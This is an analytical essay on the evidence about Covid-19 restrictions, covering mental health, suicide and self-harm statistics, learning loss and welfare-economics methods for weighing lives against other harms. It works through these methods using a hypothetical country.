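*Global prevalence and burden of depressive and anxiety disorders* (Santomauro, Mantilla Herrera and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the pandemic added 53 million cases of major depression in 2020, a rise of 27.6%, and 76 million cases of anxiety disorders, a rise of 25.6%. *Comparison of mental health symptoms before and during the covid-19 pandemic* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 137 studies that questioned 134 groups of people both before and during the pandemic. It found that most changes in symptoms were close to zero, and reported "a high level of resilience" instead of a mental health crisis.

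Much of this disagreement comes from how the two teams expressed the change. Santomauro and colleagues counted people ill enough to be classed as having a disorder, while Sun and colleagues measured the change in average symptom scores, in standard deviations. In the general population, depression scores rose by 0.12 standard deviations, which is below the 0.2 conventionally considered a small effect.

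A small shift in the average can move many people over a high cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of people above the cut-off is

1 − Φ(c − d),

where c is the distance from the old average to the cut-off, d is the rise in the average, both in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Santomauro and colleagues estimated that 2.47% of people would have had major depression without the pandemic, which puts c at 1.965. If everyone's score rises by 0.12, the share above the cut-off becomes 3.25%, nearly a third more. Their own estimate for the pandemic year was 3.15%. For depression, then, the two studies largely agree. About seven more people in every thousand became depressed, which is a large relative rise and a small change in the average.

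The match is worse for anxiety. Sun and colleagues found a rise of 0.05, which would increase cases by about 11%, although their uncertainty interval includes the rise of about 0.11 needed to match the larger estimate. Their 2026 update, Sun, Wu and colleagues' *Comparison of Mental Health Symptoms Prior to and During COVID-19*, covers 186 groups and reports a rise in depression scores of only 0.07, equivalent to about 18% more cases. These conversions are rough because real symptom scores do not follow a bell curve exactly.

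The two teams also used different data. Santomauro and colleagues had only 48 studies, nearly all from high-income regions, and estimated the change in 204 countries and territories from infection rates and the fall in people's movements. They estimated the largest increases in depression in North Africa and the Middle East (37%) and South Asia (36%), but had no surveys from either region. Sun and colleagues had no studies from low-income countries either, and their first estimate for depression in the general population came from only four groups.

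Santomauro and colleagues accepted surveys of different people before and during the pandemic, with baselines as early as 2013. With an old baseline, a rise that was already under way can be mistaken for an effect of the pandemic. Sun and colleagues avoided much of this problem by requiring a baseline from 2018 or 2019 and mostly the same participants before and during the pandemic. But people who become very unwell may stop answering surveys, which would make the change look too small. Most of Sun and colleagues' data also came from 2020, so their results show little about the long restrictions of the following winter.

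A Norwegian study identified mental disorders through diagnostic interviews instead of questionnaire cut-offs. The share of people with a current disorder was 15.4% just before the first restrictions, 9.0% that spring and 11.9% by late summer. Each round included only a few hundred people, but the figures show no clear surge.

### Who got worse

An average rise of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt slightly worse, or that one person in ten got worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. The review by Sun and colleagues and its update show differences between groups.

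| Group | Change in depression symptoms, 2023 review | Change in depression symptoms, 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Women | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Older adults | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Parents | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Children and adolescents | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.09 |
| People with existing mental health conditions | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Women were the only group whose depression, anxiety and general mental health all worsened. Santomauro and colleagues also found a larger increase among women, and gave extra childcare during school closures, less secure jobs and domestic violence as possible reasons. The difference between the sexes is uncertain, however, because Sun and colleagues found only small, statistically insignificant differences when they compared men and women within the same groups.

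The evidence on young people is mixed. Santomauro and colleagues found larger effects at younger ages. A 2023 review by Madigan and colleagues found that depression symptoms among children and adolescents rose by 0.26, nearly three times the figure in the 2026 update. Many of the studies behind the higher figure had fewer than 100 participants or a baseline from before 2018, and Sun and colleagues excluded these. *Longitudinal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on child and adolescent mental health*, a review, lists eight studies that found an increase in anxious and depressed symptoms, nine that found no change and five that found a decrease. These results may all be right, because children's lives at home differed so much.

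Santomauro and colleagues put the extra loss of healthy life in 2020 at nearly 20 million DALYs, close to the 19.3 million years of life lost that Ferreira and colleagues calculated from that year's under-reported Covid deaths. That is just under one day of healthy life per person worldwide. In the invented country, even if the strict policy caused a mental health loss on that scale and the light one caused none, the loss would cancel only about a tenth of the nine days of life per inhabitant that the strict policy saves. But the estimate covers only one year and only people ill enough to be diagnosed, so it leaves out milder unhappiness, which affected far more people.

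### Suicide and self-harm

Suicides did not increase in most of the countries studied, although many people had feared they would. The largest early study, which Sun and colleagues summarise, covered 21 countries up to the end of July 2020. It found no significant increase in any of them, and decreases in 12 countries or regions. A later update with 33 countries had similar results. *The impact of the first year of COVID-19 pandemic on suicides* (Lantos and Nyári, 2024) compared 2019 with 2020 in 27 countries linked to the European Union and found no increase in almost two-thirds of them. A review of more than 40 countries and regions put the suicide rate at 11.4 per 100,000 people before the pandemic and 10.7 during it.

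Japan was an exception. According to *Trends in Suicidal Mortality and Motives among Working-Ages Individuals in Japan*, the number of women who died by suicide rose from 6,091 in 2019 to 7,068 in 2021, while the number of men barely changed until 2022, when it rose. *Assessment of Suicide in Japan During the COVID-19 Pandemic vs Previous Years* (Sakamoto, Ishikane and colleagues, 2021) dates the first increase to July 2020 for women and October for men. Japan's first state of emergency, which relied on voluntary compliance, had ended in May. Recessions usually affect working-age men most, but *The Effect of Voluntary Staying at Home on Japanese Female Suicide* shows that this increase was largest among young women.

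Batista, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 and suicide in Japan from March 2020 to February 2023*, estimated that the crisis caused about 11,000 additional suicides, and that unemployment explained less than a tenth of them. If each person would have lived another 40 years, that is 440,000 lost years of life. Japan recorded about 72,000 Covid deaths over the same period, which at five to ten years each is 360,000 to 720,000. On these assumptions, the suicides cut short about as many years of life as the virus did, despite being far fewer than the Covid deaths. However, the estimate depends heavily on its baseline. Even in 2022 Japan had only about 1,700 more suicides than in 2019, so most of the 11,000 must come from expecting the earlier decline to continue.

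In *Changes in child suicide rates and characteristics during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Odd, Knipe and colleagues (2026) counted 111 probable suicides among children in England in the year to March 2020, then 124, 145 and 118 in the next three years. They found little evidence of a trend, but the numbers were too small to rule out an increase of up to 11% a year. In Brazil, the suicide rate among women aged 15 to 19 rose abruptly by about 6%, according to *Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Suicide Mortality in Brazil*.

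Self-harm increased in places where suicide did not. In Sweden, the rate of hospital-treated self-poisoning among girls aged 10 to 19 had fallen by 2.5% a year since 2005. Battista, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *Did the COVID‐19 pandemic impact on time trends in self‐poisoning in youth*, found that it rose by 19% a year from March 2020 to the end of 2021. It did not rise among boys. The increase was largest among girls aged 10 to 14, whose schools had stayed open. The earlier decline had probably levelled off before the pandemic, but the change in trend remained significant after they allowed for this.

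### After the restrictions ended

In England, the share of children aged 8 to 16 with a probable mental disorder rose from 12.5% in 2017 to 20.3% in 2023, after restrictions had ended, according to figures that Odd and colleagues cite. Among those aged 17 to 19 it rose from 10.1% to 23.3%. If restrictions were the main cause of young people's distress, it should have eased once they ended. There was no survey between 2017 and 2020, so nobody knows how much of the rise came before the pandemic.

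In the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's survey of American high-school students, the share reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 37% in 2019 and 42% in 2021, and was still 40% in 2023. Most of the increase came before the pandemic, though the rise between 2019 and 2021 was also large. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries*, a worldwide study of illness up to 2023, describes a similar pattern for depression and anxiety. It lists several competing explanations, including social media, the cost of living and greater willingness to report symptoms. The pandemic probably made an existing problem worse, and its effects on friendships and school attendance may have made some of the harm last. In England the share of pupils missing at least a tenth of their lessons rose from 10.9% in the last full school year before the pandemic to 22.5% in 2021–22.

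### Counting harms in the United States

*The unintended health effects of U.S. COVID-19 Lockdowns* (Taylor, Cuadros and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Health Affairs Scholar*, examines how American stay-at-home orders and closures of workplaces and schools affected health, other than through Covid-19 itself. It covers 132 studies with 454 outcomes, of which 339 (75%) had worsened. The share was 93% for mental health, 94% for obesity and 97% for child development and education. Results for injuries were more mixed, with fewer road accidents but more gun and knife wounds. Among vulnerable groups, such as ethnic minorities and people on low incomes, 90% of outcomes had worsened, compared with 70% for the general population.

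The reviewers marked each outcome as worse, better or unchanged according to whether the study had found a statistically significant effect, then counted the results. The counts show that researchers repeatedly found harms across many areas of life, but not how large those harms were. A study of a million patients can detect a change too small to matter, while a study of fifty can miss a serious one. A paper that reports eight related measures also counts eight times.

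The reviewers took the outcomes from the studies' abstracts. They think this led them to undercount harms, but abstracts tend to leave out results that showed no effect, so relying on them could also have inflated the share of outcomes that worsened. Researchers who suspected harm were also more likely to look for it.

Most of the studies had weak designs. Eighty-four compared people before and after restrictions began, and 35 looked at a single point in time. Neither design can separate the effects of a stay-at-home order from those of the epidemic that prompted it. Only six studies were quasi-experimental, meaning they tried to imitate an experiment by using differences in timing or place. Of their 27 outcomes, 19 had worsened, again about 70%. These better studies therefore support the overall direction of the findings, but some used fairly indirect measures. One used Google searches for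 words such as "loneliness", and another tracked visits to mental health facilities.

One of the six shows that the direction of a change can be misleading. Reports of child maltreatment in New York City fell between March and May 2020, but the researchers thought it more likely that abuse was going unreported because teachers were no longer seeing the children.

The 75% cannot show whether lockdowns were justified overall, because Taylor and colleagues excluded Covid-19 infections and deaths from their search. They say in their introduction that lockdowns had little or no effect on Covid mortality, but they cite other research for this and did not test it. In the invented country, the strict policy could worsen every outcome on their list and still prevent 25,000 deaths compared with the light one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the harms, but the 75% reflects only the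 direction of effects.

### Learning loss

At the peak of the closures, about 1.6 billion pupils were fully or partly out of school. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had fallen behind by 0.14 standard deviations, or about 35% of what they normally learn in a school year. The gap opened early in the pandemic and had not closed by the time of the latest studies. It was wider in mathematics than in reading, and wider for children from poorer homes. None of the studies covered low-income countries, where many children had no way of learning remotely.

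Learning loss tended to grow with the length of the closure. Across 41 countries, Patrinos (2023) found that each week of closure was associated with a loss of about 1% of a standard deviation. In the Netherlands, where schools closed for eight weeks and most homes had fast internet, Engzell and colleagues found that primary pupils lost about a fifth of a school year. This is roughly the length of the closure, so the average pupil learned almost nothing at home.

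Countries that kept schools closed for longer also differed in other ways, so comparisons within one country are more convincing. Jack and colleagues (2023) compared neighbouring school districts in 11 American states. The share of pupils who passed mathematics tests fell by about 13 percentage points less in districts that taught fully in person than in those that taught remotely. Bollyky and colleagues found no link between school closures and scores across whole states, but state averages hide differences between districts, so the district evidence is stronger. However, parents in districts that reopened early may also have differed from parents elsewhere.

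Reading scores in the first three years of primary school did not fall in Sweden, which suggests that open schools protected young children's learning. But between 2018 and 2022 the mathematics scores of Swedish 15-year-olds fell by about 20 points in the OECD's international tests, more than the average fall of about 15. Long closures therefore probably caused much, but not all, of the loss in the countries that used them. Illness, absent teachers and falling standards before the pandemic could explain some of the rest.

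If Patrinos's figure applied to the invented country, each pupil would lose 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20 standard deviations of learning under its three policies, or 10%, 30% and 50% of a school year by the conversion that Betthäuser and colleagues use. If the country had 1.5 million pupils, moving from moderate to strict restrictions would lose them 300,000 school years of learning in total and prevent 13,000 deaths. The country could reduce that loss by keeping schools open and closing something else, but the three policies do not allow this.

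The effect of school closures on infections is uncertain. Walsh and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 studies of closing and reopening schools. Among the better studies of closures, half found no effect on transmission and half found reductions of up to 60%. Most closures began at the same time as other restrictions, so their separate effect is hard to measure.

The alternative to closing schools was to make them safer with masks, ventilation, testing or smaller classes. Cochrane's *What were the unintended consequences of school-based measures* maps the side effects examined in 60 studies of such measures from 25 countries. It does not cover full closures or estimate learning loss. Of the 60 studies, 29 examined health and wellbeing, two examined whether the measures widened health inequalities, and none examined effects on health and social services. Governments therefore know little about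 how the harms of these measures compare with those of closing schools.

### Whose interests counted

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers did not always prioritise children and did not properly consider how closing schools would affect them. The order in which England reopened in 2020 supports this. Pubs opened on 4 July, but most secondary pupils did not return to full-time lessons until September. This was partly because the summer holidays were close and schools needed time to prepare, but ministers also had to defend a daily count of infections and had no equivalent count of lost learning.

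England cancelled its national primary-school tests in 2020 and 2021, and teachers' assessments replaced exams for older pupils. The share of A-level entries (the main exams at 18) awarded one of the top two grades rose from 25% in 2019 to 44% in 2021, which wrongly suggested that pupils had learned more while schools were closed. A short test for a random sample of pupils each term, like the household survey that tracked infections, would have shown the learning losses much sooner.

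### Restrictions, illness and fear

Okazaki, Tsujimoto and Yamada (2025), in *The Impact of Government Lockdowns on the Mental Health*, reviewed the evidence on lockdowns and the general population's mental health. They rated its certainty as very low for every important outcome, so the true effect could be very different from the estimates. The estimates also vary. *COVID-19 and common mental health symptoms in the early phase*, a summary of earlier reviews, reports that depression symptoms rose by 0.83 standard deviations during social restrictions, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.37. Reviews of studies that followed the same people over time found rises of around 0.2.

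In the second half of 2020, the Australian state of Victoria was locked down for nearly four months while most of the country had few restrictions and very little virus. This was close to an experiment, and Butterworth and colleagues (2022) used a long-running national survey to compare mental health in the two places. They found that lockdown caused a modest average decline in mental health, with larger effects on people in their twenties and mothers of young children. Victoria also had more infections than other states, so fear of the virus may account for part of the difference.

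The evidence on closing schools is somewhat better, because places with similar epidemics reopened them at different times. Felfe and colleagues (2023) compared German states and found that longer closures worsened adolescents' quality of life, especially among younger adolescents and those in cramped homes. In California, children's mental health improved after schools reopened, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *School reopening during COVID-19 pandemic associated with improvement in children's mental health*. That study covered only privately insured children in relatively well-off areas, and the effect may have been larger among poorer children.

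But distress also rose without a lockdown, as it did among girls in Sweden and young women in Japan. Santomauro and colleagues' model linked depression to infection rates as well as to reduced movement, though they warned against treating either as a cause in itself. Aknin and colleagues (2022) used repeated surveys in 15 countries and found slightly more distress where rules were stricter, and also where more people were dying. Verdery and colleagues (2020) estimated that each American Covid death left about nine close relatives bereaved. At that rate, the invented country's light policy would leave about 225,000 more people grieving than its strict one, so lifting restrictions would also carry a risk to mental health.

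## One measure of welfare for everything

A government that knows how each policy would affect deaths, poverty, distress and schooling may still not know which policy is best, because it also has to decide how to weigh these harms against each other. Economists have three main methods for putting every effect on one scale. Cost-benefit analysis converts all of them into money, and the WELLBY method converts them into points of life satisfaction. A social welfare function ranks outcomes by combining the wellbeing of all individuals.

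### What people pay for safety

Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on small changes in the risk of death, usually using the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the money people would together give up for risk reductions that prevent one expected death. Adler and colleagues describe someone who would accept a pay cut of up to $1,000 a year to lower their annual risk of dying by 0.1 percentage points. A thousand such people would together give up $1 million a year to prevent an average of one death a year, so the VSL is $1 million. This does not mean that any of them would agree to die for $1 million.

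Suppose someone has an income y, a chance p of dying this year, and wellbeing of u(y) if they survive and 0 if they die. Their expected wellbeing is (1 − p)u(y). Cutting the risk by a small amount Δp adds u(y)Δp. Paying a small amount w for the cut loses (1 − p)u′(y)w, where u′(y) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. The most they would pay is the w that makes the two equal, so

VSL = w/Δp = u(y) / [(1 − p)u′(y)].

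A rich person has a higher u(y) and a lower u′(y), because an extra dollar matters less to them. Their VSL is therefore higher than a poor person's even when the two have the same preferences.

The formula works only for small risks. According to *What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic*, a person with a VSL of $7 million would pay about $7 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. At the same rate, an old person with a 3% chance of dying of Covid-19 would pay $210,000 to remove it, which few could afford.

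Economists estimate the VSL from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, or from surveys. Layard and Oparina (2021) describe the weaknesses of both methods in *Living long and living well*. American government agencies, which have tended to use wages, valued a prevented death at $6 million to $10 million in 2011 and 2012. The wage method assumes that workers know the risks they take and have alternatives. The LPE Project's *The value of a statistical life* objects that many essential workers in 2020 had little choice but to accept more danger for little or no extra pay, which economists using this method would interpret as a sign that they valued their lives less.

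The British government prefers surveys, which gave it a lower figure of £1.6 million. But people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. In one study, 40% of respondents offered the same amount for a risk reduction of 4 in 100,000 as for one of 12 in 100,000. People also ask for almost five times as much to give up a safety improvement as they would pay to get it.

### What a year of life is worth

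The VSL is the same for a death at 85 as for a death at 45. Many economists therefore divide it by the average number of years people have left, which gives the value of a statistical life-year. Adler and colleagues put the typical American figures at about $10 million for a life and just over $300,000 for a life-year.

In the invented country, moving from light to moderate restrictions costs $8 billion and saves 120,000 life-years, or about $67,000 per life-year. Moving from moderate to strict costs another $12 billion and saves another 130,000 life-years, or about $92,000 per life-year. The light policy is therefore best if a life-year is worth less than $67,000, the moderate policy if it is worth between $67,000 and $92,000, and the strict policy if it is worth more than $92,000.

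The World Health Organization has suggested that a treatment is good value if a QALY (a year of life weighted by health) costs less than a country's income per head, and may be worth it at up to three times that. The invented country's income per head is $40,000. Its government would choose the light policy if it valued a QALY at that amount, the moderate policy at twice that and the strict policy at three times. British analysts use different official values for different purposes, and the invented country could also end up with any of the three policies depending on which of these it used.

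| British official value | Approximate value in dollars | Best policy in the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Health service's usual limit, £30,000 per QALY | $40,000 | Light |
| Government value, £60,000 per life-year | $80,000 | Moderate |
| Government value, £1.6 million per death | $2.1 million, or $210,000 per life-year at ten years per death | Strict |

The health service's limit is the least suitable for judging a lockdown because it reflects a fixed budget, in which money spent on one patient is unavailable for others. Most of the income lost in a lockdown would never have gone to hospitals. The other two values conflict because the average person has far more than ten years left to live, so dividing £1.6 million by ten gives £160,000 per year, well above the government's own value of £60,000.

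The 2020 policy brief *Assessing the Wellbeing Impacts of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Three Policy Types*, by Adler, Bradley and colleagues, shows the same sensitivity in an epidemic model. It compares suppressing the virus in one long lockdown with controlling it through repeated short ones, and varies the week in which the policy begins. With a VSL of 150 times income per head, early suppression is best. With a life-year worth three times income per head, suppression is still better than control, but letting the virus spread first is also acceptable. With a life-year worth only one times income per head, acting very late is best, despite the enormous death toll.

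### Points of life satisfaction

The WELLBY method adds up life satisfaction, scored from 0 to 10, across people and years. According to Layard and Oparina, it assumes that a step from 3 to 4 counts as much as a step from 7 to 8, that a dead person scores 0, and that people in misery get no extra weight. Average life satisfaction in rich countries is about 7.5, so each year of life lost counts as a loss of 7.5 WELLBYs.

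This makes a year of life worth far more money than the usual methods do. Research on income suggests that a 1% rise raises life satisfaction by only about 0.002 points. For a person with income Y, one extra pound therefore adds 0.2/Y points. The sum x that, taken in small amounts from many people, would cost as much wellbeing as one lost year of life satisfies

x × 0.2/Y = 7.5, so x = 37.5Y.

At an income of £20,000, a life-year is worth £750,000, more than 12 times the government's figure. Layard and Oparina note that traditional values of a life-year would not have justified most lockdowns, although the public supported the lockdowns. That support is weak evidence for the higher value, because people whose wages the government was paying with borrowed money had not yet felt the full cost.

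In *Miles Kimball's Discussion of "When to Release the Lockdown"*, Kimball reports an objection from Paul Frijters, a fellow economist, that 0.002 is about ten times too low for income losses that people notice. If so, a life-year is worth £75,000, close to the government's £60,000. Kimball's own team used a broader measure of wellbeing and found an effect between 0.003 and 0.008. He adds that people who lose income in a lockdown also gain free time, which makes the loss less painful than a pay cut.

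In the invented country, moving from moderate to strict restrictions saves 130,000 years of life, or 975,000 WELLBYs. That is about 0.1 points of life satisfaction per inhabitant for one year, so the strict policy is better unless it lowers the average by 0.1 points more than the moderate one. Losing an extra 3% of income would lower life satisfaction by only 0.006 points, or 0.06 if Frijters is right.

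Poverty alone could use up most of the margin. If a year in poverty lowers life satisfaction by 2 points, the strict policy's 400,000 extra poverty-years amount to a loss of 800,000 WELLBYs. One lost year of life is then as bad as 3.75 poverty-years, which is within the range of 2 to 4 that seemed reasonable for α. Less than 0.02 points would be left for distress, lost schooling and everything else. By comparison, average life satisfaction in the United Kingdom fell by about 0.3 points between the year to March 2020 and the following year, according to the Office for National Statistics, though that fall includes fear and grief as well as the effects of restrictions.

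### When to end the lockdown

In April 2020, Layard, Clark and colleagues used WELLBYs in *When to Release the Lockdown* to estimate when Britain should end its first lockdown. For each month, they compared ending it on the first day with waiting another month. They assumed that people would still keep two metres apart afterwards and that elderly and vulnerable people would continue to isolate.

| Effect of ending on this date instead of a month later (thousands of WELLBYs) | 1 May | 1 June | 1 July | 1 August |
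|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 480 | 660 | 860 | 1,030 |
| Less unemployment | 790 | 820 | 840 | 860 |
| Better mental health | 200 | 230 | 260 | 300 |
| More confidence in government | 90 | 130 | 220 | 320 |
| More schooling | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| More Covid deaths | −1,580 | −1,580 | −1,580 | −1,580 |
| More road deaths, commuting and pollution | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Net effect | −270 | 10 | 330 | 630 |

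The gains from ending the lockdown grow over time because more businesses close and people lose more patience with the government each month. The net effect for June is almost zero, so the lockdown was still worth keeping at the start of that month but not at the end. Layard and colleagues estimate that the best date to end it was around mid-June.

The estimate for deaths matters most. It assumes 150,000 further Covid deaths if the lockdown ended on 1 May and 5,000 if it ended on 1 September, with the number falling in a straight line between those dates. Each month of lockdown would therefore save about 35,000 people. It also assumes that each would live another six years, which at 7.5 points a year comes to 1.58 million WELLBYs.

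Small changes to these assumptions change the best date a lot. If each victim would have lived five more years instead of six, the best date is mid-May. If each would have lived ten, it is later than 1 September, the last date they considered. The evidence on years of life lost supports anything from five to ten. Kimball also criticised their treatment of the epidemic as too static. If lives saved rise in a straight line with the length of lockdown, a month in August saves as many as a month in May, but if infections keep halving, each further month should save fewer.

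Schooling counts for little in the table because they valued it in money first. They estimated that opening schools a month earlier was worth £7 billion, about 4% of a month's national income, and converted this into WELLBYs at 0.002 points per 1%. Any harm first valued in money will look small under this method. The table also seems to contain a slip, since it values a month's avoided carbon emissions at 70,000 WELLBYs and the text at about 7,000, but correcting it would change the date by only a few days.

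Layard and colleagues called their numbers "purely illustrative" and gave no range of uncertainty. They argue that ministers have to make the same guesses anyway, and that writing them down lets other people change them. This is a good argument for the method, though not for the mid-June date. Writing down the guesses showed that the date depended heavily on how long the victims would otherwise have lived, which researchers could investigate.

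### Where the scale starts

Giving death a score of 0 is a strong assumption. If people see life at 2 as no better or worse than death, losing a year at 7.5 is a loss of only 5.5 points. Layard and colleagues knew of a survey that put this neutral point at 2, but they kept the full 7.5 to give death enough weight.

Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, show how much the value of saving a life depends on the neutral point. Ignoring grief and discounting, the value of saving someone who would live L more years at wellbeing W is (W − N) × L, where N is the neutral point. Saving a person who would live 30 more years at a wellbeing of 7 is worth 60 WELLBYs if N is 5, and 150 if N is 2. The eight survey estimates of N they collected range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82.

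| Neutral point | Basis | WELLBYs per life-year | Extra fall in average life satisfaction at which strict and moderate tie (invented country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Layard and colleagues | 7.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.56 | Lowest survey estimate | 6.9 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Survey cited in British Treasury guidance | 5.5 | 0.07 |
| 2.82 | Average of the eight estimates | 4.7 | 0.06 |
| 5 | Middle of the scale | 2.5 | 0.03 |
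| 6.05 | Highest survey estimate | 1.5 | 0.02 |

With a neutral point of 2, the 400,000 extra poverty-years alone would make the moderate policy better than the strict one if each year in poverty lowers wellbeing by 2 points. That neutral point would also move the best date for ending the British lockdown from mid-June to about the start of May.

Setting the neutral point at either 0 or 5 has troubling implications. If it is 0, no life could be worse than death, even one of constant agony. If it is 5, prolonging the life of anyone who scores below 5 would count as a harm, and many people around the world score below 5. Dupret and Plant think that 5 is at least a principled choice for a scale of happiness, because a person at the midpoint is neither happy nor unhappy. For life satisfaction, they think it may be up to individuals to decide where the neutral point is.

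Much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. The two estimates above 5 come from asking where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance, and what level would make an extra year minimally acceptable. The other six come from more direct questions about death, non-existence or whether life is worth living, and all fall between 0.56 and 2.54. Those questions are closer to the choice a government faces in a pandemic, so a neutral point of up to about 2.5 seems the most defensible. But six of the eight estimates come from samples of fewer than 130 people, and the other two, from a survey of 1,800, mixed several definitions of wellbeing.

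Layard and colleagues applied the national average life satisfaction score of 7.5 to everybody who might die. Using each person's own score would value saving an unhappy person less than saving a happy one, a problem similar to the disability objection to QALYs. The average avoids this, though it probably overstates how satisfied very ill people are.

### Giving more weight to the worst-off

A sum of WELLBYs does not show who loses them. Social welfare functions can take account of that. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's wellbeing, w, without weights:

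W = Σ wᵢ.

The prioritarian rule gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. A common version is

W = Σ wᵢ^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where γ (gamma) is the degree of priority. If γ is 0, the rule is utilitarian. If γ is 1, the formula uses the logarithm of each person's wellbeing instead. Suppose one person's wellbeing is 4 and another's is 8. A utilitarian would not take one point from the better-off person to give 0.6 points to the other, because the total would fall. A prioritarian with a γ of 1 would, because ln(4.6/4) is larger than ln(8/7).

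The utilitarian rule still favours giving money to poorer people, because an extra dollar adds more to their wellbeing. *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom, 2021) uses a formula in which one dollar adds as much wellbeing for an American with an income of $16,250 as $88 does for one with an income of $152,750.

They asked how much national income the United States should be willing to give up for a year to prevent every Covid death until a vaccine arrived. In their model, the poorest fifth of people over 65 had a 5% chance of dying and would each pay about $6,200 to avoid it. The richest fifth had a 1.6% chance and would each pay about $119,000, which is 19 times as much to avoid a risk about a third as large. Textbook cost-benefit analysis adds up these amounts, so it gives more weight to saving rich people than poor people.

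| Who bears the cost of control | Cost-benefit analysis | Utilitarian rule | Prioritarian rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly poorer people | 36.8% | 15.3% | 10.6–13.1% |
| Everyone in proportion to income | 36.8% | 26.4% | 20.3–24.0% |
| Mainly richer people | 36.8% | 40.9% | 38.2–41.0% |

The table gives the largest acceptable loss of national income when only people under 65 bear the cost. Under cost-benefit analysis, the acceptable loss is the same whoever pays. Giving priority to the worst-off lowers it when poorer people pay, because their losses count most. Many of the very worst-off are also young, poor people who would die early whatever the government did, so a lockdown would reduce their income without lengthening their lives.

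The percentages are not a guide to policy, because the model assumes that an uncontrolled epidemic would not reduce national income at all, although people's own caution would have caused much of the economic damage even without restrictions. The more useful result is that a government that cares about poor people has stronger reasons to suppress a virus if it also replaces their lost income.

Analysts usually apply one average VSL to everybody so that they don't value rich people's lives more, but they still count a dollar lost by a poor family the same as a dollar lost by a rich one.

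### Strict and lax triggers

Adler and colleagues used a social welfare function to compare lockdown policies. They simulated the American population over two years, divided into eight age groups and five income groups. Under the strict policy, a lockdown began when Covid patients filled 30% of intensive-care capacity and ended when they filled 20%. Under the lax policy, the thresholds were 70% and 60%. Each lockdown cut contacts by 50% to 90%, and people also reduced their contacts on their own when infections rose. In the model, income fell in proportion to contacts.

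Moderately strict lockdowns cost the most income because they lasted a long time without getting the virus under control. Loose lockdowns with a lax trigger did limited economic damage because much of the damage came from people's own caution. Very tight lockdowns also did less damage because they reduced infections enough for the economy to reopen. Stricter policies generally prevented more deaths, but with the lax trigger, cutting contacts by 80% could lead to more deaths than cutting them by 60%, because it left more people without immunity when the second wave arrived.

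The example of the invented country uses the opposite assumption about costs, that the moderate policy costs less than the strict one. If the moderate policy cost more, it would be worse on both deaths and income, and so worse overall whatever price was put on a life-year.

Adler and colleagues combined income and length of life into equivalent income, the yearly income that would make a healthy 100-year life as good as the life a person actually has. Someone who earns $70,000 a year and dies at 65 might consider that life as good as living to 100 in good health on $40,000. They tested different degrees of inequality aversion. At a level of 2, a gain to someone half as well off as another person counts four times as much as the same gain to the other person, and at a level of 10 it counts 1,024 times as much.

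This large difference barely changed the ranking. At both levels, the strict trigger was better than the lax one and the tightest lockdowns were best. One reason is that although old people have had long lives, they spent much of them in poorer times, so preventing their deaths often helps people who are badly off over their lifetimes.

The ranking changed when only the very worst-off counted. These are the youngest people who die at the end of the pandemic's first year under every policy. They lose income during a lockdown and gain nothing from the lower death rate, so the strict trigger looked worse for them unless the lockdowns were very tight.

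Moving from a lenient policy to a middling one made younger and poorer groups worse off. Moving from the middling policy to a stringent one made every group better off, and the rich elderly gained most. With a virus more like Omicron, tight lockdowns still did best, but the strict trigger no longer had a clear advantage.

These results support either firm or light measures over intermediate ones, but they depend on perfect knowledge of the virus and a rule that stays the same for two years. Testing and isolation are also the model's only ways to cut transmission at low economic cost, so it provides little evidence on whether masks or ventilation could have replaced lockdowns.

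A social welfare function must also specify whether to judge fairness ex post, by how people's lives turn out, or ex ante, by their prospects beforehand. Thoma, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, gives an example with a population of 10 million. In the first case, everyone faces an extra 0.002% risk of losing 30 WELLBYs. In the second, 1,000 people face an extra 10% risk of the same loss. About 200 people would lose in the first case and 100 in the second, but many people would find the first fairer because everybody shares the risk. Covid-19 was closer to the second case because the risk was concentrated among old and ill people.

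### Can small losses outweigh a death?

All three methods can let many small losses outweigh a few deaths. The philosopher Kauppinen (2021), in *How (Not) to Make Trade-Offs Between Health and Other Goods*, thinks this is wrong. He proposes a "Justifiability Constraint", which requires any principle for trading one person's interests against another's to be one the losers could reasonably accept. If closing businesses saves ten elderly people but deprives 100,000 others of their Christmas bonuses, he would close the businesses. He would give the bonuses no weight, however many there were, because no individual could decently ask for one if it meant someone else would die. If closing businesses instead made 10,000 people homeless, he would keep the businesses open, because homelessness is serious enough to weigh against a death.

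Kauppinen would therefore sort harms by seriousness. He would weigh the weakest claims against each other first, then carry whatever remained up to the next level, and never let trivial claims alone decide against someone's life. In his invented example, a population of 100,000 has 3,000 deaths without restrictions, 600 with moderate ones and 300 with strict ones. He chooses the moderate restrictions because the strict ones, while saving 300 more people, would leave another 1,500 destitute, cause significant mental health problems for 4,000 more and put 500 children permanently behind at school.

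The objection applies to the British lockdown study. Layard and colleagues estimated that a year of unemployment reduces the unemployed person's wellbeing by 0.7 WELLBYs, and everyone else's by another 2.1 in total, because it makes people with jobs afraid of losing them. Three people out of work for a year therefore outweigh a lost year of life, mostly because of small amounts of worry among people who are still employed. Without that worry, it would take 11 people, and the best date for ending the lockdown would move from mid-June to mid-August. Kauppinen's principle would also exclude small losses of income and the small benefits of cleaner air and less commuting.

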